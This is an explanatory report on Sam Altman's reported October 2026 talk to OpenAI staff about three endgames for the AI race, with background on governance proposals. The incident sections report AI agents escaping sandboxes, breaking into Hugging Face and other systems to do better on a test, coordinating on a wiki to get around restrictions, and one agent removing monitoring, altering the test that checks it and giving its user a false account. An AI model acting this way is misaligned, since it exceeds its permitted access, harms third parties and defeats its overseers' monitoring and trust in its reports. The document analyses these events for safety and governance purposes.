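# Sam Altman's October 2026 talk to OpenAI staff on three endgames for the AI race

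## What Altman told OpenAI staff

In mid-October 2026, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman talked to employees about three ways to deal with the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Governments could set up an international agency to police AI developers, modeled on the one that inspects nuclear sites. The leading developers could merge. Or a single company could get far enough ahead to cut everyone else off from AI chips. Altman seemed to prefer the agency, and he called the single-company path terrible. He also told staff that OpenAI had a year to decide which path to push for.

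Everything public about the talk goes back to one article, The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI, Including One Where a Single Firm*, which appeared on Monday 19 October 2026 and dated the talk to the week of 12 October. The reporters, Stephanie Palazzolo and Amir Efrati, relied on two people with knowledge of the meeting, according to *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026), an account on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu).

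The race runs mainly between the few companies that train the most capable models, known as frontier labs, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* calls for frontier labs to agree on shared safety principles. Any of them might want to slow down to test a system more thoroughly. But a lab that slows down alone may lose customers and investors to its rivals, and the danger remains because the rivals carry on. A month after the talk, at the New York Times' DealBook Summit on 18 November, Altman called "the race dynamic in the fog of war" a bad thing and asked for more caution, as Katz (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. Each path he had described to staff is a way to end the race or make it less dangerous.

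### The three paths

The first path is an international organisation that enforces safety standards on AI developers. Altman models it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. The labs would stay separate and could keep competing while under inspection.

Altman called the second path the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The main labs would merge or channel their research through one shared institution, which would supply new models to the countries that cooperate with it. About ten years ago, Hassabis suggested an AI institution like CERN, the particle physics laboratory that European states founded together.

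Altman called the third path the "Eliezer plan", after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In it, one company builds self-improving AI first, grows enormously rich from it, and uses that economic power to deprive all other developers of computing power, or, in Altman's words, to "melt everyone else's GPUs". "Obviously I think that one's terrible," he told staff, and said he had included it for completeness.

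Altman seems to have outlined these paths without working out the details. According to 虎嗅网, the talk gave no clear answer to the questions that would decide whether an agency has real power: whether it could make a company hold back a model, or whether its inspectors could enter a lab and examine unreleased systems. The fullest retelling of the report, 龙's *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, adds that the first path would require every country with frontier developers to take part. It names economic strength as the means for the third path, but doesn't specify whether the winning company would buy up the chips, outbid its rivals for them or do something more aggressive.

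Neither man proposed quite what Altman described under his name. CERN's members jointly run a collider. *奥特曼曝出SI三大终局！最强AI只剩一家，否则熔掉全世界GPU* (2026), from the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元 (Xinzhiyuan), points out that Altman's version goes much further, because competing companies would pool the research itself. Yudkowsky did write about burning all GPUs in a 2022 essay, but as an example of how drastic an act would have to be to stop others from building a catastrophic AI, and he said there that he was not advocating it. This concern about other builders also explains why an attack on every competitor's hardware is in a list of ideas for developing AI safely, since it makes sense there only to someone who thinks the main danger comes from the next builder, and the one after that. Some at OpenAI also heard a jab at Anthropic in the plan's nickname.

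Altman gave staff a reason for disliking the third path. He wants people to stay in control of the technology, 龙 writes, and does not want too few people to hold power over the industry. He also told them that OpenAI must not fall behind its competitors in the meantime.

### Superintelligence, self-improvement and chips

Definitions of superintelligence vary. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a* (2026) describes superintelligence as the point at which AI can outperform the smartest humans. OpenAI has used a looser standard, systems smarter than humans "across a large number of critical actions", in the wording of MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. A system could meet the looser standard and still fail at many things that clever people do well. The difference hardly matters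 in a conversation among employees, but it matters a lot to an agency that polices superintelligence, because the agency has to know which systems fall under its rules.

Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, is AI improving AI, so that each generation speeds up the development of the next. Building a new model involves writing the training code, running experiments, reading the results and deciding what to try next. As AI does more of this work and does it better, the next model arrives sooner and is even better at the work. In June 2026, OpenAI wrote that "AI doing AI research" would determine the pace of progress within a few years, as The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports.

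A made-up example shows why the third path depends on RSI. Suppose two labs follow the same course, one of them six months behind the other, and each generation of AI halves the time it takes to build the next. The leader needs six months to get from its first generation to its second, then three months, then six weeks. When the leader finishes its second generation, the follower is just finishing its first. Four and a half months later, the leader has its fourth generation and the follower still has only its first. The lag is still six months, but the gap has grown from one generation to three. Under these assumptions, a six-month lead could be enough to decide the race, whereas in an ordinary technology race it would be a nuisance to the company behind.

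The example makes strong assumptions. Even experiments designed by a very clever system take time and computing power to run, so progress might compound far more slowly than in the example, or for only a few rounds. Altman's third path requires progress to compound fast enough to make one company much richer than the rest before they catch up.

Computing power, or compute, comes mostly from chips called GPUs (graphics processing units), which do many calculations at once. Most AI systems train and run on them. Fortune (2023) put the price of one at thousands to hundreds of thousands of dollars and noted that Nvidia made most of them. Even OpenAI has run short of GPUs. In the spring of 2023 it announced a version of its model that could take in much longer texts, but few users got it. Altman blamed the lack of GPUs, according to a developer who had been at a meeting with him. The company's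 needs have grown a great deal since. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported that OpenAI's project to build an automated AI researcher was to run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs and similar chips.

AI development depends on chips, which are expensive and come from few suppliers. Two of Altman's paths rely on this for opposite purposes. In one, inspectors can count chips and track the electricity they draw, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. Altman and two colleagues suggested this in a 2023 essay on governing superintelligence. In the other, a company can target the same chips to stop its competitors.

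The IAEA and CERN, the institutions behind the first and second paths, do different jobs. The IAEA, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear facilities that belong to others. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that it policed civilian nuclear energy even while the United States and the Soviet Union built up their arsenals. CERN is a laboratory where scientists from many countries do research together. Some people were already using the phrase "CERN for AI" before the talk. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, argued for one in a lecture at Berkeley. *My recent lecture at Berkeley* describes a development effort meant to ensure that the technology is designed "securely, safely, and in the global interest", though Brundage says he is not totally sure it is the right overall plan.

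### How firm the account is

No transcript or recording of the talk is public. The Information's article about it is paywalled except for the headline and a short summary. Other public details come from journalists who retold the article. 龙 gives the fullest version, 虎嗅网 gives the reporters' names and the number of their sources, and 新智元 describes some of the setting. *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026), from the Pakistani newspaper The News International, gives Altman's English wording.

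Palazzolo and Efrati's article almost certainly contained the details on which these accounts agree. All of them give the same three paths and the same two nicknames. The News International has the sentence about the third path being terrible in English, and 龙 and 新智元 each have a Chinese sentence that closely matches it. The phrase about melting GPUs is in the article's own headline.

What Altman said is less certain. All four retellings draw on one article, which relies on two unnamed people "with knowledge of the meeting", who may not have been there. In the reporters' favour, they evidently have sources inside the company and had reported Altman's words to staff before. Their earlier article, *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps ‘Spud’ AI Model* (Palazzolo and Efrati), reported that Altman had given up direct oversight of the safety and security teams to concentrate on raising capital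 and building data centres.

Altman's public statements also support the report's account, at least of the first path. At a summit in India in February 2026, he said that the world "may need something like an IAEA" for AI, as Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reported. In a July op-ed for the Financial Times, he named the IAEA as one of several models. His reported preference for such an agency when speaking to his staff is therefore among the least surprising parts of the report. But the op-ed also proposed a forum that would both set standards and make the technology available to nations and companies that follow the rules. In the talk, supplying AI models to cooperating countries was part of the Demis plan, so Altman may see the paths as less separate than a list of three suggests.

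It is less certain how strongly Altman favours the agency. According to 新智元, the two sources thought he appeared to favour it, and 龙 describes him as leaning towards it. The summary printed above 龙's article describes this as explicit support. The weaker wording is closer to what the sources could know, since they were giving their impression of a speaker who had set out some options. The talk did not commit OpenAI to anything, and 虎嗅网 notes that it was not a formal strategy document.

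The word "endgames" also needs caution. It is in the headline, but nothing shows that Altman used it. The report's summary describes the paths as "three proposals the industry has discussed" for how to develop AI safely. Because an endgame is how things finish, the headline can make the talk look like a forecast, as if Altman told employees that one of these three futures is coming. Going through other people's proposals is a much more ordinary thing for a chief executive to do. It also better fits his remark about completeness, which makes sense for a survey of ideas but very little for a prediction. Some retellings made a different mistake. *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼在内部沟通时提出一种AI安全方案* (2026), a news flash from 新浪财经, the finance service of the Chinese portal Sina, said that Altman had proposed the merger himself.

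新智元 calls the occasion an all-hands meeting, while 虎嗅网 calls it only an internal staff meeting. They also disagree about when Altman complained that the industry had too few workable ideas for a "speed limit" on AI. 新智元 reports that he said this in the talk to introduce the three paths, but 虎嗅网 places the complaint on an earlier occasion. If 新智元 is right, Altman presented the three paths as an answer to a question about slowing down; otherwise, the reporters or people retelling the talk made that connection. The open summary of the report does not show which account is correct.

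Only The News International reports that the agency would audit models before release and independently verify safety at every frontier lab in the world, and that Altman saw the Demis plan as a possible way to prevent an uncoordinated arms race. These details may come from the full article, or they may equally be a journalist's guess at what an AI version of the IAEA would do. Until another account confirms them, they are weak evidence of what Altman said. Even the careful retellings contain mistakes. 龙 calls Hassabis the former head of DeepMind, while The News International and 虎嗅网 describe him as still in charge.

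Neither 龙 nor The News International includes any comment from OpenAI on the report, or from Hassabis or Yudkowsky on the plans named after them.

The talk is also easy to confuse with remarks Altman made to employees a few weeks earlier. In September 2026, he told them that OpenAI might slow its most advanced work and try to coordinate with other labs. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* connected those remarks with warnings from OpenAI's own scientists and from former employees of leading AI companies, and noted that any industry-wide agreement could conflict with antitrust law.

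## The security incidents and staff disputes before the talk

By the time of the talk, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models twice in three months, both times because AI agents had escaped their test environments. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out tasks with many steps and little human direction. Developers test unreleased agents in a sandbox, a digital environment usually isolated from the internet.

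### The summer breaches

The worst incident came in July, when thousands of OpenAI agents escaped their sandbox and hundreds of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, and they broke into Hugging Face's servers to get information that would help them do better on it. OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July and moved to shut the agents down. The agents had also got into the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, and into a user's account at another service that OpenAI did not name.

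OpenAI had missed earlier signs of trouble. The first came in about late May, when an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and other agents going online without permission, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which summarises the company's technical report. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents using the message board to move through the network. On-call staff decided the test could continue. OpenAI found the attack on Hugging Face 23 days later.

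Another incident in May became public only because two outsiders came across 15,000 edits on a German wiki, which OpenAI agents had turned into a message board for getting around restrictions. OpenAI already knew about this and had declined to disclose it, according to The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki*.

OpenAI took the Hugging Face attack very seriously. It paused some training for two weeks from late July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). On 18 August it announced tighter security and monitoring for its sandboxes. It also brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. In late September, after many more disclosures, Altman still called the attack "the most severe event we've seen".

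Other labs had incidents too. Anthropic reported two in late July. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Anthropic then paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to Nolan (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber testing. In early August, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system. An independent testing company had set up the test wrongly and left the model with internet access, according to Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

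OpenAI disclosed a similar case. On 29 July the testing company Irregular told it that OpenAI models had been able to reach the internet during an exercise that was supposed to be offline. The name of the exercise's fictional target happened to match a real web address, and a model broke into the real website. OpenAI judged that the cause was a badly configured test, not a sophisticated escape.

These cases differ in what the models seem to have recognised. In 龙's retelling, The Information reported as background to the talk that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had intruded on or damaged computer systems even when they "knew" they should not. That can't be true of the Irregular case, where the model mistook a real site for part of the exercise. It fits the agents on the German wiki much better, since they were exchanging ways around restrictions. Google's part is the least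 documented of the four, as 龙 names the company but gives no date or victim.

### The September escape and the training pause

On Sunday 20 September, during a test of searching for information, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be offline found a way to send queries to a public chatbot. The damage was slight compared with July, but this was the first unauthorised internet access OpenAI had reported since announcing its new sandbox controls in August. OpenAI wrote that the incident "exposed a gap in our controls over network restrictions".

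Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept going for another two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports that the kill switch failed. This failure is arguably more worrying than the escape, because developers can expect to miss occasional gaps in a sandbox, and an automatic stop is meant to limit the harm when an agent finds one.

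On Friday 25 September, OpenAI announced a pause that covered more than training. Micah Carroll, who leads the company's preparedness work on recursive self-improvement, wrote that "all inference for our most capable models remains stopped", meaning that OpenAI had stopped running them entirely, even for tests. The company said it would resume after confirming that the gap was closed and doing more red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail.

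Accounts differ on when the pause began. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, places the decision on the Friday, a few hours after another disclosure. But Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, which would put the start of the pause on 20 September, the day of the escape. Carroll's use of "remains" also suggests that the models had already been off for some time.

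OpenAI announced the restart only on 23 October, four days after The Information's article. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company had tightened its security controls and barred internet access while training frontier models. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the September escape to a configuration error that gave the model limited access. If the date of 1 October is right, Altman gave his talk about two weeks after training restarted, while the public still thought it was on hold.

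### How large the problem was

During the week of the pause, OpenAI and outside researchers also disclosed several older incidents. OpenAI agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online and breached an Australian government website. On a US Department of Education site, agents found keys that gave access to government data, but they gathered only already public information. Agents also exceeded their instructions by taking freely available material from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, and posting it elsewhere. OpenAI was concerned enough about these cases to warn the agencies. The Education Department found no evidence of any effect on its website or databases.

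Transluce, an independent AI research firm, thought there was more to find. It said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the Department of Education site, and that one may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not confirmed the attempt on the department's site or answered Kahn's questions about the exchange.

*Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) gave a much larger number, citing unnamed sources who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which models had done something an outside evaluator would find problematic. The count includes failed attempts and tests in which the companies were trying to provoke bad behaviour, and most of the episodes are not known to have harmed anyone. The labs also run a great many tests, so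 even a low rate of bad behaviour can produce a large count. In one experiment, where the task was impossible without escaping the sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5 percent of runs. At that rate, 200,000 runs would produce 3,000 attempts. The total therefore reflects how much testing the labs do more than how dangerous a typical model is.

Mills reported that some people at OpenAI regarded the Hugging Face incident as a one-off and expected later incidents to be milder because controls had improved. The September escape partly supports their view, since querying a chatbot is far less harmful than breaking into a company. Other executives and safety researchers doubted that any lab could prevent all such behaviour. Today's agents keep trying when blocked, so a developer would have to anticipate every route an agent might take, including routes no person has thought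 of.

In late September, OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).

### Two agents weaken monitoring in October

The next two incidents happened during ordinary work. On 3 October, GPT-6.1 Sol was helping researchers repair an internal evaluation process. It had been told not to send messages on Slack, the workplace chat service, and it wrongly applied this instruction to automatic safety alerts and switched them off. On 6 October, GPT-6 Astra removed a link to a monitoring system while editing a program, and changed the test that checked whether monitoring was in place. When the user asked about this, Astra's answer did not match what it had done.

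According to 虎嗅网, OpenAI disclosed both incidents on 20 October and gave neither its highest severity rating. Both affected the company's internal oversight systems. Radar Digital's *OpenAI agents disable internal safety mechanisms* (2026) reports that OpenAI strengthened its protections afterwards but admitted that it could not satisfactorily explain what the agents did. They may have been too persistent in finishing their tasks, or they may have had a more specific tendency to avoid monitoring.

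The first incident looks like an instruction read too broadly. The second is harder to dismiss, because an agent deliberately concealing something would also change a test and then give a false account of its work. But an agent trying only to make its program pass every check might do the same, and one case isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. A better sandbox would not have prevented the second incident, because Astra was allowed to edit the program, including the monitoring.

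### The three dismissals

OpenAI's staff had already challenged its president, Greg Brockman, that year. Lovely's *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (2026) uses internal Slack messages to describe the dispute, which began when employees saw a preview of a company blog post on 1 June. In August, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which watched for catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026).

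OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers became public on 1 October. The company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Sinkewicz's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (2026). A company spokesperson said they had broken "the trust essential to our work" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

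The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, replied in a public letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said the company told him he was fired for the way he communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face attack, so talking to METR was, in Korbak's words, his job. Balesni was working with other companies on OpenAI's commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and according to the letter he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In the letter, the three also warned that the dismissals had made staff less willing to speak freely about safety, and urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside monitors into the company.

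On 9 October OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It said the three researchers had violated clear policies on sensitive information, but did not specify what they had shared.

Without that detail, outsiders can't judge who is right. A company that asks an outsider to investigate still has good reason to control which documents it shares, and a researcher could break its rules while sincerely trying to help the investigation. OpenAI may also have applied its rules unusually strictly to people whose work had become inconvenient. The researchers' concern about a chilling effect applies in either case, because employees who see colleagues lose their jobs after dealing with an outside evaluator will be more careful about what they tell the next one. According to 龙,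 some staff privately doubted the company's commitment to safety after the dismissals.

### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, announced his resignation in an essay for The Atlantic at the start of October. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" (quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026) and argued that this approach no longer works as AI becomes more capable. His main example was the company's failure to stop its agents from going rogue during testing. He described his former colleagues as smart and hard-working, but thought the rush from one launch to the next kept them from taking enough care.

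Robinson proposed instead that AI labs be run like nuclear power plants. He called for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). The idea is that people make mistakes, so a plant needs enough independent safeguards that no single mistake leads to disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," Robinson wrote (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*).

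The summer's events support much of this. In June, it took only a few people on call to let a test continue toward the attack on Hugging Face. In September, one automatic stop failed and nothing else ended the run for two and a half hours. A second safeguard might have helped in both cases.

The comparison is limited because engineers understand reactors well enough to list most of the ways they can fail, and a reactor does not look for gaps in its own safety systems. OpenAI could not fully explain what its agents did in October. Extra layers help most when they fail independently, but an agent that can edit several of them may weaken them together. Robinson's proposal would probably have prevented some of the summer's damage, but it gives less protection against behaviour nobody has anticipated.

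OpenAI answered that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

### How these events relate to the talk

The Information included the incidents and the dismissals in its background to Altman's remarks. According to 龙's retelling, OpenAI was working as hard as it could to build complete safety mechanisms before its next major model. Nothing public shows that any of this caused the talk, and Altman had been suggesting an international agency since 2023. The case is especially weak for the October monitoring incidents, because OpenAI published them after the talk and staff in the room may not have known about them. 虎嗅网 treats those incidents as a separate matter.

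The incidents show some of what an agency would have to deal with. Most of the known breaches involved models in testing, so inspections limited to released products would have come too late. OpenAI and Anthropic each decided on its own when to pause and resume training, at the risk of losing ground to competitors. They also largely decided what to tell the public, though US plans for incident reporting could take that choice away from them. An agency that relied on companies' reports would not have learned about the German wiki in May, because OpenAI knew about it and chose not to disclose it.

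## Altman's calls for an international AI agency since 2023

Altman first set out a detailed plan for an international AI agency in *Governance of superintelligence*, an OpenAI essay dated 22 May 2023 that he wrote with his fellow founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They thought that AI might outperform experts in most fields within ten years, and that the world would probably end up needing "something like an IAEA" for the projects building it. Their plan did not depend on companies reporting on themselves.

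This agency would have authority over any project above a certain threshold of capability or compute. It could inspect systems, require audits and test whether developers met safety standards. It could also limit how widely developers deployed their systems and set security requirements. The three founders hoped that tracking compute and energy use would make this workable.

The founders wanted the agency to deal only with existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, and leave countries to decide matters such as what an AI may say. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would need no licence or audit. Companies could start by voluntarily adopting some of what an agency might one day require, and individual countries could follow, though the founders did not name one to lead.

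They also suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit how much AI capability grows each year, backed by the new agency's power. Alternatively, governments could set up a joint project for the developers to join. So the 2023 plan already included a way to slow AI down. The founders did not want to stop it altogether, because they thought that would take something like a global surveillance regime and might still fail.

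"Governance of superintelligence" argued that stopping superintelligence would be difficult, partly because it gets cheaper to build every year and the number of people building it is growing rapidly. Those trends would also make the proposed agency's job harder. If it found developers by their chips and electricity use, it would have more of them to find each year, including smaller ones. It could ignore small projects only as long as they stayed harmless.

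### Lighter rules in 2025

Two years later, Altman was arguing against strict rules. In May 2025 he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful models would be disastrous for the US lead in AI. In a submission to the White House that year, OpenAI asked that developers be given freedom in exchange for following "clear, common-sense technical standards". It described the United States as competing with a Chinese Communist Party "determined to become the global leader by 2030".

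The company was also promoting a very different kind of international coalition. OpenAI set out to build a coalition "to promote U.S.-built democratic AI" in an undated document on OpenAI for Countries, its programme for working with foreign governments. Countries in such a coalition would be partners and customers, and there would be no inspections.

Altman's emphasis had clearly moved from restraining the race to winning it. He could fairly answer that none of this contradicts the 2023 essay, which exempted the AI systems of its day and called for an agency only "eventually".

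### The agency returns in 2026

Altman made the nuclear comparison again in New Delhi in February 2026. He now treated safeguards as urgent. According to Outlook India, he predicted that by 2028 most of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres.

OpenAI brought China into the proposal in May. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters in Washington that the United States could use its lead in AI to build a global body and "have countries around the world, including China, potentially participate". Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) adds that the body could resemble the IAEA, of which China is a member. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026) describes a body led by the United States with China as a member, but Lehane had only raised the possibility of China taking part.

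The clearest statement about slowing down came on 8 June in *Built for broad benefit*, a plan by Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). They called for an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI efforts and reduce catastrophic risk. One goal was to let the world act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed", so that safety work could keep pace. They left out the inspections and audits proposed in 2023, and did not say whether the organisation could order a slowdown or would only help governments and companies agree on one. They also did not name a country to lead, although five days earlier OpenAI had backed a leading US role in setting international standards (OpenAI, 2026), in its public policy agenda.

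The same plan committed OpenAI to building an automated AI researcher and projected that AI would be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. It argued that people need AI's help to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend. That may be right, but it also means OpenAI was asking for a way to slow AI development while working on the technology most likely to make a slowdown necessary.

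In his Financial Times op-ed of 1 July, Altman proposed a US-led forum that could govern the labs and "guard against the commercial pressures that can lead to unsafe racing". The idea had come up at a G7 summit in France, where executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met world leaders, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Analysts writing for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thought the G7 should accept the companies' help with standards only if the resulting agreement was enforceable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for a more prescriptive approach, closer to the rules US aviation regulators impose.

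### Standards without licences

On 9 September, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) urged Congress on OpenAI's behalf to pass mandatory safety requirements for the few labs building the most capable systems. He also announced support for several California bills, including some that OpenAI had earlier declined to endorse, and attributed the change to the recent jump in AI capabilities. He wanted common international standards for "when and how development should slow or stop", and thought the United States would need credible rules of its own before it could lead other countries.

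Twelve days later, OpenAI published a fuller international proposal, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, whose closing section is headed "The United States should lead". The work would run through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, together with national industry bodies. It would build on a network of government AI safety institutes. *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) lists ten partner countries, which do not include China: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom.

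OpenAI suggested that the standards cover how to measure how much research AI does on its own inside a company, and which automated research should trigger immediate human review. Countries would also classify incidents on a common severity scale. In *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways* (Curi, 2026), an OpenAI official said the company wanted standards for incidents in testing as well as after release. Such standards would have covered most of the summer's breaches.

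But no international body would have power over a lab, unlike the inspector proposed in the 2023 essay, who could demand audits. OpenAI wrote that the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", and that each government would decide whether to put them into law. It compared them with the technical standards that countries share in aviation and finance without giving up national authority.

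There is a good case for starting with shared measurements. An agency cannot enforce a limit on self-improving AI until developers measure self-improvement in the same way, and governments can agree on measurements much sooner than on inspectors. But shared measurements do little about the race, because a lab that sees its rivals catching up can report its numbers accurately and carry on unless its own government tells it to stop.

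Altman took the proposal to the UN Security Council on 23 September, at a meeting France had convened. According to Stanciuc's *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (2026), it was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Altman said the two main dangers were that AI could take the future out of people's control or give a small group far too much power. He asked for common standards that would let countries compare evidence and verify compliance, and for secure channels for governments and companies to share incidents quickly. Neither Stanciuc nor ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that he named a body to verify compliance.

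He was much stricter about what companies should do. He argued that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable, whether the estimate is 10 percent or 0.1 percent, and that companies should not train a model without a strong case that it will stay under human control. Taken literally, this would rule out a great deal. Three days earlier, OpenAI's automatic shutdown had failed to stop one of its agents.

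Altman and Amodei both promised the Council that they would slow down if they saw a threat. ABC News pointed out that their companies had both released new models in the week since they first called for "pacing" the frontier. Other governments might therefore want something firmer than a promise, although the releases don't show that the promises were empty, since a company can release a finished model while slowing work on the next one.

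### How governments answered

The day before, President Trump had told the UN General Assembly that the United States totally rejects any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, as Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reported. He said he would not "stifle growth" in something he expected to be bigger than the industrial revolution, and that the Justice Department would watch the technology. He also boasted of leading China "by a lot" and promised to keep that lead. Kovac (2026), in *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*, notes that he compared the warnings about AI to those about climate change.

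Trump's position rules out an agency with power over American labs, at least while he holds to it. It may not rule out OpenAI's proposal of 21 September, under which the United States would lead and every government would keep the final say. OpenAI published that proposal the day before Trump spoke, so it was not responding to him. Still, Trump had already dismissed calls to slow AI down, and a company hoping to win over his administration would have had good reason to promise there would be no licences.

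His government was meanwhile talking to China directly. Curi reported that, the weekend before the speech, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed a dialogue in which each country would notify the other of AI incidents that threatened national security. *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (Ruberry, 2026) describes the contacts as tentative and mentions a possible hotline. A hotline would do far less than an agency, since it would carry news only after something had gone wrong and would give nobody the right to inspect a lab. But it would need only two governments, the ones whose companies matter most.

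Neither Curi nor Ruberry reports any answer from Beijing to OpenAI's proposal. The closest thing to a Chinese response in this coverage is the talks with Bessent. A Chinese official would have reason to be wary of the proposal, because the standards would go through a US government office and come from a company that had told the White House a year earlier how important it was to stay ahead of China.

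Other leaders at the UN wanted more than Trump would accept. Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral system for managing AI risk, with independent oversight. He argued that Cold War rivals had recognised the need to manage a shared threat to their existence, according to 정 (2026), in *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다*. His proposal is close to the agency in the 2023 essay. President Emmanuel Macron of France proposed that countries pool money and compute to build an advanced open-source model, so that none of them becomes a vassal of a great power. His plan would reduce dependence on the United States and China, but it would add another developer to the race.

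In 2025 the UN General Assembly created an independent scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue on governing it. At the dialogue's first meeting, in Geneva in July 2026, Guterres said that an experiment was under way on whole societies "without a plan and without consent" (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). Neither the panel nor the dialogue can force a lab to do anything. The Security Council can make decisions that bind UN members, but the United States and China can each veto them.

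### What the October talk added

In his talk to staff three weeks after the UN meeting, Altman returned to the nuclear model and to enforcement. The main proposals differ as follows.

| Date | Who would lead | Power over AI development | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | No country named | Inspections, audits and limits on deployment; possibly a yearly cap on capability growth | Not mentioned |
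| May 2026 | United States | Not specified | Could take part |
| June 2026 | No country named | Coordinated slowdown when needed | Not mentioned |
| July 2026 | United States | Standards, with access to the technology for those who follow them | Not named |
| 9 September 2026 | United States, once it has rules at home | Standards for when to slow or stop | Not mentioned |
| 21 September 2026 | United States, through CAISI | Technical standards that each government may adopt or ignore | Not among the ten partners |
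| October 2026 (talk) | Not reported | Enforcement of safety standards | Needed, if every country with frontier developers must join |

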